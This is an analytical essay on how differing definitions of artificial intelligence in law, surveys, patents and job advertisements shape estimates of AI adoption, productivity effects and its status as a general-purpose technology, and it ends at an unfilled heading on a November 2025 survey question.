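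The returns rule makes a decision, so it too satisfies the 2019 wording. The OECD's discussion of the 2023 version includes the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop", but as part of a driving system that does many other things, so it is unclear whether a rule on its own counts as AI. Under the AI Act, a rule on its own does not count, and the retailer's scripted chatbot would almost certainly fall outside the law's definition.

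The expert system is harder to classify than the table suggests. The Commission names expert systems, including early ones for medical diagnosis, as an example of AI, but later in the same document it mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. People wrote all of XCON's rules, so a strict reading of the recital could exclude it. The best argument for including it is that XCON combined hundreds of rules to reach a specification that nobody had written down, whereas the returns rule only triggers an action. The Commission does not say how much combining is enough, so a returns chatbot with 400 interacting rules would be a borderline case.

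Chess programs are also a borderline case. The OECD uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, as an example of an AI system that reasons in complex ways with knowledge supplied by people. The Commission excludes a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a hand-made formula, which is essentially how Deep Blue worked. The two bodies therefore appear to disagree about Deep Blue, even though their definitions of AI are almost the same.

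The language model is easy to classify. The OECD's 2019 definition does not mention content, but the OECD regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, which the definition covers. Strictly speaking, the AI system is the writing tool built around the model, and the model is only a component.

In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, lawyers at Linklaters complain that the Commission's guidelines "leave plenty of grey". They add that this may matter little in practice, because the law's main duties concern a few narrow categories in which the technology will often clearly be AI. That is reasonable for legal purposes, but the ambiguity matters more for statistics, because an adoption rate covers every firm, including the many whose only candidate for AI is a simple forecast or a scripted chatbot.

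### How survey designers read the definitions

Researchers can also cite the same definition and count different systems. In their study of Danish firms, Pulito and colleagues derived their emphasis on data-driven learning over rule-based automation from the OECD's 2019 wording, although that wording mentions neither learning nor data. The OECD's explanatory memorandum on the 2023 version expressly includes symbolic systems, which can reason from knowledge supplied by people. A firm whose only advanced software was a modern rule-based system like XCON would count as an AI user under the memorandum, but probably not in the Danish results.

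The Danish researchers' reading is defensible. If "rule-based automation" means only simple rules like the one for returns, their reading is close to the European Commission's. But their categories depart from the definition they cite, because they place automated decision-making systems outside core AI, among "other advanced technologies", although the OECD lists decisions as one of AI's outputs. The researchers acknowledge that firms now commonly build such systems with machine learning and that the boundaries between their categories are not fixed.

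The OECD has itself used a narrower definition in a survey with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the business school INSEAD. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Firms* contains the questionnaire. Respondents read that AI displays intelligent behaviour and acts with some autonomy to achieve goals, and that such systems process data "using statistical machine learning". The machine learning requirement excludes XCON, the returns rule and the employee's spreadsheet formula. A language model qualifies, although the examples given, such as machine translation, fraud detection and self-driving vehicles, do not include writing new text.

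The next questions may partly undo this precision. They ask whether the firm uses AI for each of ten purposes, including demand forecasting, warehouse automation and giving users automatic solutions on service desks. A manager at the retailer could easily answer yes to the last one with the scripted returns chatbot in mind. Respondents may think more about the example in front of them than about a technical phrase from the start of the questionnaire.

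For household surveys, the ITU group considered the OECD's definition but proposed a quite different one, which defines AI as technologies that "imitate logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity", and that let technical systems perceive their surroundings and solve problems to achieve a goal. Austria's statistical office had adapted this text from a definition by the European Parliament. The definition compares machines with human abilities, as did most of the policy definitions in Krafft's sample. Language models fit it easily, unlike spreadsheet formulas. An expert system imitates logical reasoning but not creativity, so it counts as AI only if the definition doesn't require all four abilities.

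The firms saw their survey's definition before they answered, whereas the ITU group intended its definition for the people who design questionnaires and train interviewers, because technical terms might confuse respondents. The group recommended asking about specific activities or areas of life, and only about cases where people know they are using AI. Someone who follows film recommendations without knowing that they come from an AI system would count as a non-user.

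The questions can be much narrower than the definition behind them. Austria's question, reproduced in the ITU report, asks about tools that generate texts, images or other content, and gives ChatGPT as an example. A person who uses only a navigation app could answer no, even if the app perceives its surroundings and plans. The answers are therefore better evidence about generative AI than about everything the definition covers.

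### General-purpose AI and general-purpose technology

The AI Act has a separate category called "general-purpose AI models". It covers models that learn from large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems. Large language models are the main example. They learn to predict the next word, a form of self-supervision in which the training exercises come from the data itself. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

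This legal term describes how many tasks one model can perform, while the economists' term "general-purpose technology" describes a technology's spread and influence across the economy. A new language model could meet the legal definition on the day of its release, before any firm had used it. The retailer's demand forecast does not meet the legal definition because it performs a single task. But machine learning may be a general-purpose technology if it spreads through forecasting, fraud detection and medicine, even though each model is specialised. Pulito and colleagues use the term in the economists' sense when they examine whether machine learning spreads across a firm's business functions.

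Many governments have rules or policies on general-purpose AI that do not define it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft laws from nineteen countries and the EU. Of the 101 relevant documents, 58% did not define general-purpose AI or an equivalent such as generative AI. Fifteen of the twenty binding laws and regulations among them had no such definition.

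These figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the documents. They included some general laws that explicitly extend to harms such as AI voice cloning, and a ban on voice cloning can work without a definition of general-purpose AI. The existing definitions are a clearer problem for comparing countries. Of the 52 that Schwab and colleagues found, just over two thirds do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose.

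## How the choice of definition changes an estimate

An invented example shows how much a definition can matter. It has 1,000 firms that are identical except for their software. Of these, 500 use nothing anyone would call AI, 200 use only rule-based tools such as a scripted returns chatbot, 240 use only a generative tool, and 60 use only machine learning, which they have built into production. The rule-based tools leave output per worker unchanged, the generative tool raises it by 1%, and machine learning raises it by 8%. The zero gain for rule-based tools keeps the arithmetic simple, though such systems can be worth far more, as XCON was to DEC.

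The average gain over all 1,000 firms is (240 × 1% + 60 × 8%) / 1,000, or 0.72%, regardless of how AI is defined.

### One set of firms, three definitions

Suppose three researchers study these firms. All three know exactly what software each firm has and how much the firm gained, and they disagree only about which systems are AI. Each reports an adoption rate and the difference in average gains between AI users and non-users.

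| Systems counted as AI | Adoption rate | Users' average gain | Non-users' average gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning only | 6% | 8% | 0.26% | about 7.7% |
| Machine learning and generative tools | 30% | 2.4% | 0% | 2.4% |
| All three kinds | 50% | 1.44% | 0% | 1.44% |

The first researcher's gap is a little below the true 8% because the 240 firms with a generative tool are in the comparison group and raise that group's average. This error grows as generative tools improve. If they raised output per worker by 4% instead of 1%, the gap would fall to about 7.0%, even if machine learning worked as well as before. The third researcher's gap is small because 200 of the 500 users have tools that have no effect on output.

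All three gaps are correct, but they measure different things. The 7.7% is useful to a manufacturer thinking of building machine learning into production. A shop owner who read that "AI raises output per worker by 7.7%" and bought a subscription for writing product texts would gain less than that.

Each firm in the example has at most one kind of system, but the imaginary retailer has four. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that measures of AI in a firm therefore average over a mix of applications, and that this fits the wide spread in published estimates of adoption and productivity. The explanation is plausible, though differences between studies in country, year and method could also contribute to the spread.

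### Multiplying figures from different definitions

People often estimate AI's effect on a whole economy by multiplying the adoption rate by the effect on adopters. This works for the second and third researchers, since 30% of 2.4% and 50% of 1.44% are both 0.72%. The first researcher would get only 0.46%, because that calculation leaves out the gains of the firms with generative tools.

Combining the adoption rate from one definition with the effect from another causes a much larger error. Multiplying the 50% from a broad survey by the 7.7% from a careful study of machine learning gives about 3.9%, over five times the true gain. The opposite combination, 6% and 1.44%, gives 0.09%, about an eighth of the true gain. Checking the sources would not reveal either mistake, because each figure is accurate under its own definition.

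According to the Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026), more than two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees reported using generative AI at the start of 2026. Most had mainly adopted general-purpose tools, and the economic effects were still limited. Multiplying the two-thirds share by the effect of a specialised production system would greatly exaggerate what these firms had gained.

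*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) takes a safer approach by estimating both adoption and effect in the same study. The researchers used software to detect AI-written code in millions of code contributions and put recent US adoption at around 30%. They combined adoption with their own estimate of the effect to calculate that AI saved $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion in US coding costs in 2024. The effects they found were generally smaller than those in randomised trials, so using an effect from a trial would have produced a larger total.

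### Firms in the wrong group

So far the researchers have known what software every firm uses. In practice they have to ask, and some firms give the wrong answer. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, a simple formula shows what happens to the gap:

measured gap = true effect × (share of true users among firms counted as users − share of true users among firms counted as non-users)

Under the second definition, the true effect is 2.4%. If 90% of the firms counted as users and 20% of those counted as non-users really are users, the first group gains an average of 2.16% (90% of 2.4%) and the second gains 0.48% (20% of 2.4%). The measured gap is the difference, about 1.7%.

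The same errors also distort the adoption rate. With 300 true users among the 1,000 firms, the survey must count about 143 firms as users to produce those two percentages. Measured adoption would then be 14% instead of 30%, and multiplying 14% by 1.7% gives an average gain of 0.24%, a third of the true figure.

Economists call this shrinkage towards zero attenuation. Lewbel (2007), in *Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Misclassification*, shows that ignoring misclassification causes it, and Negi and Negi (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*, trace the problem to work by Aigner in 1973. A researcher who knew the two shares could correct the estimate by dividing 1.68% by 0.7, but true use is usually unknown. Negi and Negi describe methods that recover the effect from two imperfect reports of the same thing, which for AI might be a manager's answer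 and the firm's software invoices.

The condition that errors are unrelated to the outcome requires misclassified firms to gain as much, on average, as correctly classified firms of the same true type. If AI means only machine learning and generative tools, the third researcher has wrongly counted 200 firms with rule-based tools as users. Only 60% of the counted users are then true users, so the formula gives 60% of 2.4%, or 1.44%, which matches the table exactly.

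The formula fails for the first researcher. All 60 counted users are true users, but so are 240 of the 940 counted non-users, or about 26%. The formula therefore predicts a gap of 1.8%, while the actual gap is 7.7%. The researcher has missed only the users with small gains, so the error is closely related to the outcome. A survey could exaggerate the effect of AI in a similar way if managers remember the system that changed their production and forget the one that writes their emails.

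Classification errors can even reverse the sign of an effect. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) shows this for studies that compare how users and non-users change over time. In the example, suppose the 60 firms with machine learning have had it for so long that they no longer call it AI, while the 200 firms with rule-based tools call them AI because their vendors do. Output per worker rises by an average of 0.55% at the 440 firms that report using AI and 0.86% at the other 560. AI would seem to reduce output per worker by about 0.3%, although none of the tools lowers it.

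### Better-run firms adopt first

The imaginary firms differ only in their software, but real firms that adopt AI may already have been better run or more productive than those that don't. In a simple comparison, those existing advantages would look like effects of AI.

Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, linked the management practices of 1,292 British firms in 2020 to their use of AI in 2023. They scored each firm from 0 to 1 on practices such as tracking performance and setting targets. Among firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity, those scoring 0.1 higher were about 2.7 percentage points more likely to use AI. Firms that used AI in 2023 already had higher average labour productivity in 2020, at £268,800 per worker against £193,500 for firms that did not.

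The productivity difference is weaker evidence than the management scores. Productivity varied so much between firms that a few exceptional companies could account for the difference, and productivity did not clearly predict AI use once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Some firms may also have been using AI by 2020. Even so, a researcher who compared the two groups only in 2023 could easily mistake an old difference for an effect of AI.

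Coyle and colleagues expect any misunderstanding of the term AI to make their estimates too small. That would be true if the misunderstanding were unrelated to management. But a firm that tracks its performance closely may also know more about the software it runs, which would make the link between management and AI look stronger than it is.

This problem also depends on the definition. Management scores did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, so a definition that included robots would bring in firms that differ from non-users in other ways. How firms obtain AI may matter too. In *AI Users Are Not All Alike*, Calvino and Fontanelli distinguish between French firms that buy AI and those that develop it. Castellacci reports that in their research, developers' productivity advantage remained after they allowed for this kind of selection, but buyers'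 advantage did not.

### A changing mix of systems

The systems that firms call AI also change over time. Suppose that, a year later, 200 of the 500 firms without any software buy the same generative tool. The average gain over all firms rises from 0.72% to 0.92%. Under the second definition, adoption rises from 30% to 50%, but the gap falls from 2.4% to 1.84% because a larger share of users now have the weaker tool. A newspaper could report this as a fall of almost a quarter in the effect of AI, even though every tool works as before.

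The mix has changed in this direction in the European Union. Software for automating workflows or supporting decisions was the most common type of AI in 2023, used by 3% of firms, while 2.1% used AI to generate language, according to TechRound. The share using AI to generate language rose to 5.4% in 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, and 8.8% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). A study of AI users in 2023 therefore covers a quite different mix of software from a study of AI users in 2025.

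Differences between groups of firms can arise in the same way. Heiler and Knaus (2021), in *Effect or Treatment Heterogeneity?*, show that the effect of a yes-or-no label is an average of the effects of everything it covers, weighted by how common each is. For example, Job Corps, a US training programme, raised women's earnings less than men's. Women more often trained for lower-paid service jobs and men for better-paid craft jobs. When the researchers gave both groups the same mix of training in their calculations, 73% of the difference disappeared. Likewise, if AI seems to help large firms more than small ones, the reason may be that large firms use different kinds of AI.

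Counting a firm's AI systems does not solve the problem. A firm with only machine learning has one system and gains 8%. A firm with a scripted chatbot and a text generator has two and gains perhaps 1%, so a second system appears to reduce the gain by seven percentage points. Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, call such comparisons incongruent, because going from one system to two here also means giving up machine learning. They show that the problem can arise even when researchers assign systems at random. In their data on how homework, music lessons and sports affect children's skills, leaving out incongruent comparisons roughly doubled the estimates.

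### Four questions to ask of any study

1. Which systems count as AI? Castellacci reviewed 44 studies of AI in firms and found that only 13 recorded the type of AI, and only four of those compared types.

2. In which uses? Only four of the 44 studies recorded what firms used AI for, although even the adoption rate depends on this: Castellacci cites a US survey in which 7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services and 17% used it in any business function. The same product can also have very different effects. The consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant that its competitors can buy too, and connected it to 200,000 pages of its own records of past software migrations. Castellacci reports that coding errors halved, which a firm without such an archive could not expect.

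3. Compared with whom? Non-users may have no AI, an older kind of AI, or no idea what they have. In the larger British sample, half the firms said AI was not applicable to their business and 13.6% did not know whether they used it. Coyle and colleagues left out both groups, whereas the Danish researchers counted firms that did not know as non-users. The British comparison is a sensible way to study why firms hold back from AI they could use, but it cannot describe the average firm.

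4. In which year? The year that matters is when the firms used the systems, which can be long before publication. Coyle and colleagues published their results in May 2026, but their AI users are firms that used it in 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT and before AI agents were common in business.

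## Patents and job advertisements: is AI a general-purpose technology?

Whether AI is a general-purpose technology also depends on which systems count as AI. Economists have tested the idea mainly with patents, which record inventions, and job advertisements, which show the skills that firms want. Both kinds of evidence support calling machine learning a general-purpose technology, but much less clearly support saying the same of AI as a whole.

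### The theory

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 theory explains why a technology that meets their three criteria (wide use, continuing improvement and new inventions in the sectors that use it) can affect growth for decades. When the core technology improves, inventors in those sectors can do more with it, so their work becomes more profitable. Their inventions increase demand for the core technology, which makes improving it more profitable too.

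Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, describe how this happened with electricity. Its early uses were mostly street lighting and street railways. Later, engineers improved power generation, manufacturers developed washing machines and refrigerators, and factory owners reorganised production. These later innovations did most to raise productivity. A typical invention raises an economy's productive capacity once, whereas feedback between the core sector and the sectors that use its technology can raise it repeatedly.

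An invented example shows how each side's investment raises the return to the other's. Suppose a software company can build a better forecasting model for $10 million, and retailers can redesign their ordering to use such forecasts, also for $10 million. Either investment alone creates $6 million of value, both together create $30 million, and the two sides share the value equally. If the retailers do nothing, the company receives $3 million from the new model and loses $7 million. If the retailers have already redesigned their ordering, the new model raises the company's share from $3 million to $15 million, a gain of $12 million that exceeds the model's cost. The retailers face the same choice, so both sides would profit if both invested, but neither has a reason to invest unless it expects the other to.

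Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that an economy may invest too little or too late in a general-purpose technology, which gives governments a reason to support one. This argument for supporting AI would be weaker if AI did not meet the criteria.

### Four ways to count AI patents

*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2024) applies four definitions of AI to US patents from 1990 to 2019. The keyword method searches the text of each patent for terms about learning algorithms, symbolic systems and robotics. Four of the more than forty terms ("machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition") account for most of the patents it finds. The science method counts a patent if it cites at least one scientific paper on AI. It misses any AI patent that cites no science, and only about a third of the US patents from 2019 cite any.

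The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, identifies AI patents by combining keywords with the codes that patent offices use to classify inventions. The US patent office uses the broadest method. Its staff trained a machine-learning program to recognise AI patents in eight areas, including speech, vision, planning and hardware.

| Method | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Growth, 2010–2019 | Generality (0 to 1) | Detailed technology classes per patent |
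|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 377% | 0.81 | 1.92 |
| Science citations | 178,004 | 91% | 0.77 | 1.97 |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 302% | 0.76 | 2.05 |
| US patent office | 595,047 | 107% | 0.73 | 1.64 |

In 2019, about 3% of all US patents were AI patents by the narrowest method and about 17% by the broadest. The methods also find different patents. Of the roughly 732,000 AI patents found by at least one of the four methods, only 10,062, or 1.37%, were found by all four. This is partly because the keyword set is small, which limits the possible overlap to about 7%. But fewer than one in five keyword patents are in all three of the other sets, so the keyword set is not a core that all the methods share.

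Hötte and colleagues measured continuing improvement by growth in the number of patents. They also found that a growing number of non-AI patents cited the AI patents.

For wide use, they measured generality, which shows how evenly citations of AI patents are spread over technology fields. They left out citations from within the same field and calculated:

generality = 1 − (sum of each field's squared share of the citations)

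Generality is 0 if all citations come from one field, 0.5 if they come equally from two fields, and 0.8 if they come equally from five. The keyword set's score of 0.81 is therefore equivalent to an even spread over slightly more than five broad fields, and the patent office's 0.73 to an even spread over fewer than four.

The third criterion, new inventions in using sectors, is the hardest to observe. Hötte and colleagues counted how many technology classes each AI patent belongs to. A patent on a neural network that steers a tractor, for example, might belong to both computing and agriculture. The counts show that inventors combine AI with other technologies, but not that AI made their research more productive.

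The keyword patents, the smallest of the four sets, look most like a general-purpose technology. They have the highest generality and grew fastest in the 2010s, but over the full thirty years they grew slowest, averaging 12% a year. WIPO's patents belong to the most classes at the detailed level. The patent office's set, the largest, has the lowest generality and the fewest classes per patent.

A likely reason is that the patent office counts many applications of AI as AI. Suppose one inventor develops a new kind of neural network and another uses it in a hearing aid. Later patents in many fields may cite the network, but the patents that cite the hearing aid will mostly be for other hearing aids. Counting both as AI makes the average AI patent look less general. A broad definition can therefore make AI look less like a general-purpose technology because people have found so many uses for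 it.

Hötte and colleagues suggest that researchers who study AI as a general-purpose technology use the keyword or WIPO method. This could become circular, because someone who chooses the definition that best fits the label will find that the label fits. The keywords also come from a 2018 paper, written when it was already clear that machine learning had taken off. Hötte and colleagues accept that the result may partly reflect a fashion for a few terms.

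Hötte and colleagues conclude that all four sets are consistent with AI being a general-purpose technology. That conclusion is fair, but their test sets no threshold for qualifying as one. AI patents grew faster than patents in general, but most differences in growth between AI and other candidates, such as nanotechnology and climate technology, were not statistically significant. The set of all US patents also has a higher generality score than any of the AI sets. Hötte and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since a collection of every technology will attract citations from all fields, but it means a set can score well because its contents are varied. Their other measure, the number of fields that cite each patent, avoids this problem, and AI patents score above the average patent on it.

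Patents also provide little information about the use of AI. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* comes somewhat closer by examining who applies for AI patents, and found that applicants had shifted from the core information-technology industries towards services. But patents up to 2019 largely predate today's language models. The OECD has since developed another method, described in *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data*, partly to keep up with generative AI.

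### What job advertisements add

Job advertisements can show a firm's plans before it has invented anything, and they cover firms that use a technology as well as those that develop it. Goldfarb and colleagues analysed about 202 million online advertisements in the United States from January 2010 to October 2019. They compared 21 technologies that appeared both as skills in the advertisements and in the "hype cycle", a list of emerging technologies by the consultancy Gartner. These included machine learning, robotics, cloud computing, blockchain, 3D printing, quantum computing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but not "artificial intelligence".

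| Criterion | Measure in patents (Hötte and colleagues) | Measure in advertisements (Goldfarb and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Spread of citations over technology fields | Spread of advertisements over industries |
| Continuing improvement | Growth in patents | Number and share of research advertisements |
| New inventions in using sectors | Technology classes per patent | Spread of research advertisements over industries |

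They measured spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality. A value of 0 means a technology is equally common in every industry, and 1 means all the advertisements for it are in a single industry. The other measures depend on which advertisements count as research, and these were the ones that asked for a skill in research methodology or in laboratory, medical or clinical research. This definition probably misses many software engineers who develop new models, so if anything it understates machine learning's strong results for research.

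In 2019 machine learning had the most advertisements for research jobs, and these were also the most widely spread across industries. When all job advertisements were counted, it ranked fifth for spread across industries, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and service-oriented architecture (building software from separate services). Of the four technologies with the most job advertisements, only machine learning had more than 10% of them in research. The evidence that blockchain, 3D printing and nanotechnology were general-purpose technologies was much weaker, although some people had described each of them that way.

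The same test would have missed machine learning in 2010, when few industries advertised for it. Telecommunications was the only technology that looked like a good candidate that year. Goldfarb and colleagues note that the commercial promise of deep learning became clear only in 2012, after an image-recognition competition. A low rank may just mean that a technology is young, as they acknowledge for quantum computing.

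Machine learning also shares its high rank with related technologies. Six technologies often appeared in the same advertisements: machine learning, data science, data mining, big data, business intelligence and natural language processing. In 2019, 54% of advertisements for natural language processing and 36% of those for data science also listed machine learning. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that nobody can sensibly assess the six separately, and that the group is relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology.

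This group is quite different from what most people mean by AI. Business intelligence consists largely of reports and charts about a company, and few definitions of AI include it. Robotics is often considered part of AI, and "robot" is one of the main keywords in the patent search, yet robotics and machine learning rarely appeared in the same advertisements. The imaginary retailer's demand forecast would belong to the group, but its rule-based returns chatbot would not.

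Natural language processing was the only one of the six that did not look like a general-purpose technology in 2019. Three years later, ChatGPT made language the best-known use of machine learning. The measures reflected the state of the technology at the time and were poor predictors of which of the six would spread next.

Goldfarb and colleagues checked their measures against patents. Technologies that scored well on three of the four measures also tended to have more patents and to appear in more patent classes, and the measures helped to predict patent numbers five years later. The fourth measure, the share of job advertisements in research, was lower for technologies with more patents. It is unclear how to interpret this share, since a technology that spreads will also need many people who are not researchers.

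Job advertisements don't show whether a firm hired anyone, or whether a technology spreads across business functions within the firm. Researchers in Denmark have used surveys to study that spread.

### Generative AI

The OECD paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025) reviewed the early evidence and concluded that generative AI appears to meet all three criteria. According to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, the paper found 32,780 generative AI patents in software between 2000 and 2023, 5,994 in life and medical sciences, and 1,420 in banking and finance. More than 80% of the generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 received a citation within three years.

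They also looked for the feedback in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory. Suppose a company patents a generative model, a drug company cites that patent in one of its own, and a patent on a later generative model cites the drug company's patent. An idea has then gone from the core technology to a sector that uses it and back. PPC Land reports that the number of these chains rose between 2010 and 2022. Counting them tests the theory more directly than counting technology classes. But nearly any growing field accumulates more citations of every kind, so the result would be more convincing alongside the same figures for another fast-growing technology.

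In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb made work safer and easier to see, but added little more once every workplace had electric light. If output per hour normally grows by 1% a year, and light bulbs add a total of 2% as they spread over ten years, growth is about 1.2% a year for that decade and then returns to 1%. Output per hour stays about 2% higher than it would have been without light bulbs.

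The dynamo, which generates electricity, represents general-purpose technologies. It led to further inventions, each of which raised growth again as it spread. The microscope represents what economists call an "invention of a method of invention", a tool that makes research more productive. In the example, growth could stay at 1.2% for as long as the tool kept research more productive. The categories overlap, as Baily and colleagues recognise, because demand for electric light also encouraged companies to build central power stations.

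In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, an article revised in 2026, Baily, Byrne and colleagues study generative AI alone, partly because people use "AI" too broadly for a coherent discussion of productivity. They conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but describe the evidence as "suggestive", which seems right. They acknowledge that few of their adoption figures are limited to generative AI, so the narrower definition did not solve the measurement problem.

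Baily and colleagues are also generous in what they count as evidence of further inventions. One of their main examples is ChatGPT, which OpenAI built as a way to use its own models. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's third criterion concerns inventions in the sectors that use a technology, so AI agents that handle paperwork for hospitals are a better example. As evidence that AI is like the microscope, Baily and colleagues cite an index of US patents related to AI, which rose by about half after 2018. It has stayed near the same level since 2019, so the increase came before ChatGPT. They also found that about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research since 2023. Their search terms included "machine learning", and a company that mentions AI may not have discovered anything with it.

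The evidence for continuing improvement is much stronger. Baily and colleagues point out that higher benchmark scores do not raise productivity unless people get more from the same inputs, so cost matters too. They report that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. The price per calculation also fell by about 98% between 2007, when a $349 graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and 2024, when a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion. These figures clearly describe a technology that keeps improving, but they measure the cost of building and running models, not the value of what the models produce.

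Generative AI has also begun to make discoveries itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. The agent found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The reduction grows when a program applies the method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix.

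Researchers at universities and companies use generative models to design new proteins, and laboratory tests have confirmed that some of the designs work. Most of these results come from models built specifically for proteins, not from general-purpose language models.

Researchers made discoveries with these tools, so the results are better evidence than mentions of AI in company calls that generative AI makes research more productive, as the microscope did. But a few successes are not enough to tell how often such tools help. To show that generative AI makes research more productive in general, economists would need to find that laboratories in many fields discover more for the same money.

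Even then, the effect on growth would depend on what generative AI replaces. Baily and colleagues suggest that older machine learning may be contributing less to productivity growth, in which case generative AI might only keep that growth where it was. Past general-purpose technologies also took decades to raise productivity. Depending on how they define AI, researchers could treat generative AI as the latest improvement in a single technology or as a new technology that begins as older machine learning declines.

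### Objections to the concept

Some critics think the concept is too loose to test. The economic historian Alexander Field asked in the title of a 2008 paper whether economic history needs general-purpose technologies. The category is so wide that it could admit almost anything important. For example, a list of sixteen general-purpose technologies that Baily and colleagues adapted from the economist Richard Lipsey and co-authors includes the domestication of plants, writing, the three-masted sailing ship, electricity and lean production, a way of managing a factory.

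The studies of patents and advertisements do not fully answer this objection. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they can rank technologies but have no threshold above which one counts as general-purpose. They also quote a review of earlier patent research which found that different measures "give contradictory messages when taken separately". A ranking can still show that a technology has a weak claim to being general-purpose, as it did for blockchain. The concept is useful for comparing technologies, but a statement that AI "is" a general-purpose technology sounds more precise than the evidence allows.

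Another objection is that AI has no clear boundary. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people can build AI into almost any other technology, which makes its spread especially hard to measure. They analysed about 43,000 AI inventions in patent records from 1974 to 2018 and found that inventions in AI's core fields were becoming more distinct from each other. This is a reason to doubt that AI is a single technology, although their keyword search, like the others, could find only the techniques on its list.

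In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (2020), Simone Vannuccini and Ekaterina Prytkova proposed treating AI instead as a large technical system, a term that the historian Thomas Hughes had used for electric power networks. Such a system has many parts that depend on each other, so a weakness in one can hold back the rest. The parts of a power network include generators, cables, electricity companies and regulations, while those of AI include chips, data, software and the companies that control them.

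The large-system view draws attention to things that patents mostly miss. Hötte and colleagues found no clear trend towards fewer companies holding more of the AI patents, and the four largest holders had between 12% and 18% of firms' patents in each set. But a company can control the data or computing power that others need without holding many patents. Hughes's main example of a large system was electricity, which is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology, so AI could be both. The large-system view is better for finding what holds AI back, while Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory is better for explaining why its benefits might spread.

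### Would rule-based AI have passed?

Rule-based AI would probably have met the criterion of wide use. Developers wrote expert systems for computer orders and diagnosing infections. By the 2010s, news organisations were automatically generating routine stories, a practice Baily and colleagues also attribute to rule-based systems.

Expert systems would have done worse on continuing improvement. Staff kept adding rules to XCON, the system that checked computer orders, but rules about disks and cabinets could not help a hospital diagnose an infection. Different expert systems shared only a simple inference engine. In machine learning, by contrast, a better training method or a faster chip can improve forecasts, translations and medical images at the same time. The limits on sharing also make the feedback in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory less likely, since a company that wrote better rules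 for its own products did little to improve the core technology.

The measures would have missed machine learning in 2010, but they might have given rule-based AI a good score in the mid-1980s. A count of job advertisements from that time could have shown employers in several industries looking for people to build expert systems, some of them for research. This is speculation, because the advertisements in Goldfarb's study begin in 2010 and the patents in Hötte's begin in 1990, after the boom in expert systems.

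The answer changes again if AI includes every program that follows hand-written rules. Rule-based AI would then easily pass, but mainly because it would include ordinary software, and so most of computing. Computers are on Lipsey's list, so the retailer's returns chatbot does rely on a general-purpose technology in the sense that it runs on a computer.

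## Surveys that ask firms whether they use AI

Patents and job advertisements reveal little about which firms use AI, so statisticians mostly ask the firms. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag collected estimates of the share of US businesses that used AI in 2025, which ranged from 9% to 78%. Part of this range comes from differences in which systems count as AI, and the rest from differences in which uses count, who answers and how researchers weight the answers.

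### The first US question

The main US source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million firms with employees into six panels, so each firm gets the questionnaire every twelve weeks. At the end of 2025, each survey went to about 200,000 firms and only about 20,000 replied, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve comparison of three surveys.

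From September 2023, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI. At first, 3.7% of firms said yes. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, puts the rate at 4.6% in early 2024 and 10% in September 2025.

The Bureau wanted to count substantial uses of AI. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that their estimates might leave out firms that used AI only incidentally, or unknowingly because another company had built it into their software. They still considered the figures highly relevant, because the uses they did count were more likely to matter to the business.

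When the Census Bureau tested the questions in interviews, respondents had the most trouble deciding what counts as AI, so it added a link to a definition from an older survey. Some respondents worked in accounting and knew little about their company's technology, and they tended to choose "do not know". Bonney and colleagues included these answers in the total when calculating adoption rates, whereas earlier studies of Census data had dropped them. In late 2025, about 10 to 11% of respondents did not know, and dropping them would have raised an adoption rate of 18% to about 20%.

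### The new question of November 2025

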